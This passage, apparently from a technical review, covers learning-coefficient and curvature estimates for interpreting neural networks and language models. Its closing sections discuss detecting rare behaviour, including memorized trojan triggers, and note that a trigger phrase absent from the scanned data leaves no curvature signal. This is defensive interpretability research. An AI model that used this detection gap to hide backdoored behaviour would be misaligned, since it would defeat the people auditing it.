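For a single direction with loss $\tfrac12hw^2$, and without the penalty $\gamma$, the samples are normally distributed with variance $1/(th)$. Their average loss is therefore $1/(2t)$, and multiplying by $t$ gives $\tfrac12$, whatever the curvature $h$. This is why the coefficient, unlike sharpness, does not depend on how the layers are scaled. Including $\gamma$ brings some of that dependence back.

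With the penalty included, a quadratic loss with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives

$$\hat\Lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\gamma/t},$$

which is half the effective dimension at damping $\gamma/t$. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature can compute that without any sampling. The sampled estimate therefore adds information only where the loss departs from its quadratic approximation.

### What the coefficient found in attention heads

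Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, refined the estimate by varying only one component's weights and by measuring the loss on text other than the training mixture. They applied both refinements to an attention-only language model with two layers of eight heads each.

The curves of each head's coefficient over training fell into groups that matched what the heads do. By the end of training, the lowest coefficients in the second layer belonged to heads that follow simple rules, such as matching brackets or continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, as induction heads do. Heads that had memorized many common phrases had higher coefficients. Within each layer, the number of memorized phrases explained about 80% of the variation in these heads' coefficients, though each layer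 had only five or six such heads.

Two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code, which suggested that it specializes in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues then disabled each head in turn. As predicted, the examples where disabling the suspected code head did the most harm contained more punctuation and special characters.

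They also ran the comparison with the Hessian trace, using Hutchinson's estimator. The trace showed some of the same training stages, but its curves were less stable and it separated the types of head less clearly. But it needed almost no tuning, while the learning coefficient needed careful tuning.

### Whether the samples stay close enough

The true coefficient is unknown for most networks, so Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together and whose coefficients can be calculated. On networks with up to about 100 million parameters, every sampler gave estimates that were right on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Versions that adapt the step to each parameter worked over a wider range of step sizes.

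In experiments on a small language model, plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong values without any warning sign. SGLD with RMSProp scaling, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, fails visibly when the step is too large, so it is the safer choice when the correct value is unknown.

Compression gives an indirect check on larger models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer distinct values, until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a selected range of training checkpoints, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient ($R^2=0.98$). This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the fit suggests. Both quantities grow during training, so some correlation is likely anyway. The theory also predicts a linear relationship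 with the logarithm of the number of values (the number of bits), not with the number itself. Urdshals and colleagues name sensitivity to settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values as the main limitations.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets and found that, with standard settings, no SGLD samples stayed in the region where the model's predictions hardly change. At the smaller of two step sizes, a typical weight moved by about three times its own size, and at least 21 of 24 estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient. Holding the samples in place required a penalty about 7,000 times as strong, and the loss then had almost no influence on them.

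The negative values arose because the checkpoint was not a minimum of the bracket loss, so the sampler's gradient steps improved the model. Cai isolates this effect with a linear loss. If the loss has gradient $g$ and the samples have standard deviation $h$ in each direction, the usual estimate is $-t^2h^2\|g\|^2$, although the curvature is zero. An alternative estimate based on the variance of the loss has the same size but is positive. It needs no baseline loss, but batch noise inflates it. In Cai's small image classifiers, noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at one point in training.

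The better remedy is to replace the training loss with the divergence from the model's own original predictions, as Bushnaq et al. and Ji et al. did. The checkpoint is then a minimum by construction, as it is with damped influence functions. Ji et al. also used a sampler that can reject moves, and kept the perturbations small. Their estimates ranked the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in almost the same order as the trace of the Fisher matrix did, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

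In this model, the reliable estimates added almost nothing to ordinary curvature. Higher-order terms appeared under larger perturbations. When the typical change was 40% of a weight's size, the estimate for one feed-forward block at an early checkpoint was 44% above its quadratic version, but perturbations that large also pushed such blocks out of the region where predictions are preserved. The Hessian cannot fully describe degenerate directions, but it is still unclear whether they matter for language models when weight changes are small, since this evidence comes from one model on one artificial task.

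### Behaviour that the data rarely trigger

The results in the same study also depend on the data. On artificial bracket strings, a component's coefficient had a rank correlation of 0.64 with how much removing the component changed the predictions. On brackets in natural text the correlation was 0.16, though this figure is noisier because it comes from only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 for the artificial strings. The correlations also depended on the scaling of the weights. When Ji and colleagues perturbed all weights by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to their size, the correlations were 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text.

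The dependence is most serious for rare behaviour. The following estimate is an original calculation. Suppose a direction in the weights has curvature $\kappa$ on one token in a million and zero on all others. Its average curvature is then $10^{-6}\kappa$. By the resolution rule, a Lanczos run of depth $m$ on the Gauss-Newton matrix can distinguish this average from zero only if it exceeds $\lambda_1/m^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest average eigenvalue. The table gives the smallest $\kappa$ that meets this condition, as a multiple of $\lambda_1$. For the Hessian, whose spectrum has both signs, the table gives a range from the best case to the worst.

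| Lanczos depth | Gauss-Newton matrix | Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 40,000 to 200,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 400 to 20,000 |
| 1,200 | 0.7 | 2.8 to 1,700 |

At depth 1,200, a rare behaviour could plausibly show up in the estimate, because curvature on single tokens can be far higher than any average. The runs on the largest models reached only depth 10, where the behaviour would need a curvature 10,000 times the largest average eigenvalue to show up.

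A direction that passes the limit can also go unnoticed. If the eigenvalues fall as $1/i^{0.96}$, the rate measured in the tail of one small model's spectrum, an eigenvalue 1.4 million times smaller than the largest has more than two million others above it. In a spectral density, it would be an indistinguishable part of a smooth curve.

Sample size also limits what the estimate can detect. Ten million tokens contain about ten instances of a one-in-a-million behaviour, so its measured share is typically off by about a third. A sample of 100,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing none. Confidence also lowers curvature, as it does for memorized text, so a rare response that the model has learned perfectly may contribute less than one it has half learned.

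One remedy is to choose data that triggers the behaviour more often, which requires knowing the trigger or guessing it well enough to collect examples. If half the tokens in the sample trigger the behaviour, its average curvature is $\kappa/2$, half a million times higher than before. Ten Lanczos steps are then enough if $\kappa$ is at least a fiftieth of the largest eigenvalue on the new sample. As a mild example of this approach, GitHub text separated the two induction heads when the general mixture did not.

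Measuring each example separately avoids the averaging without such a guess. The squared length of one text's gradient, with labels sampled from the model, is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the trace of that text's Fisher matrix. The blog post *Interpreting Complexity* does something similar with the learning coefficient, by recording how the loss on each input changes while a sampler moves the weights. In a digit classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, the mislabelled images had clearly higher values than the rest, and a linear classifier trained on these records identified them with over 95% accuracy. Recording 1,000 steps for 3,000 images took about 30 seconds on a laptop. The post also reports that the method flags planted trigger texts (trojans) that a large language model had memorized.

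Something much rarer than one example in ten is harder to find. Suppose a scan covers ten million tokens, about ten of which are real cases. If the method wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary tokens, it produces about 10,000 false alarms. The scan could still narrow the search for a person or another model to finish. But it cannot find a trigger phrase that is absent from the scanned texts. If a direction in the weights changes only the model's response to that phrase, the curvature along that direction is exactly zero on all of those texts.
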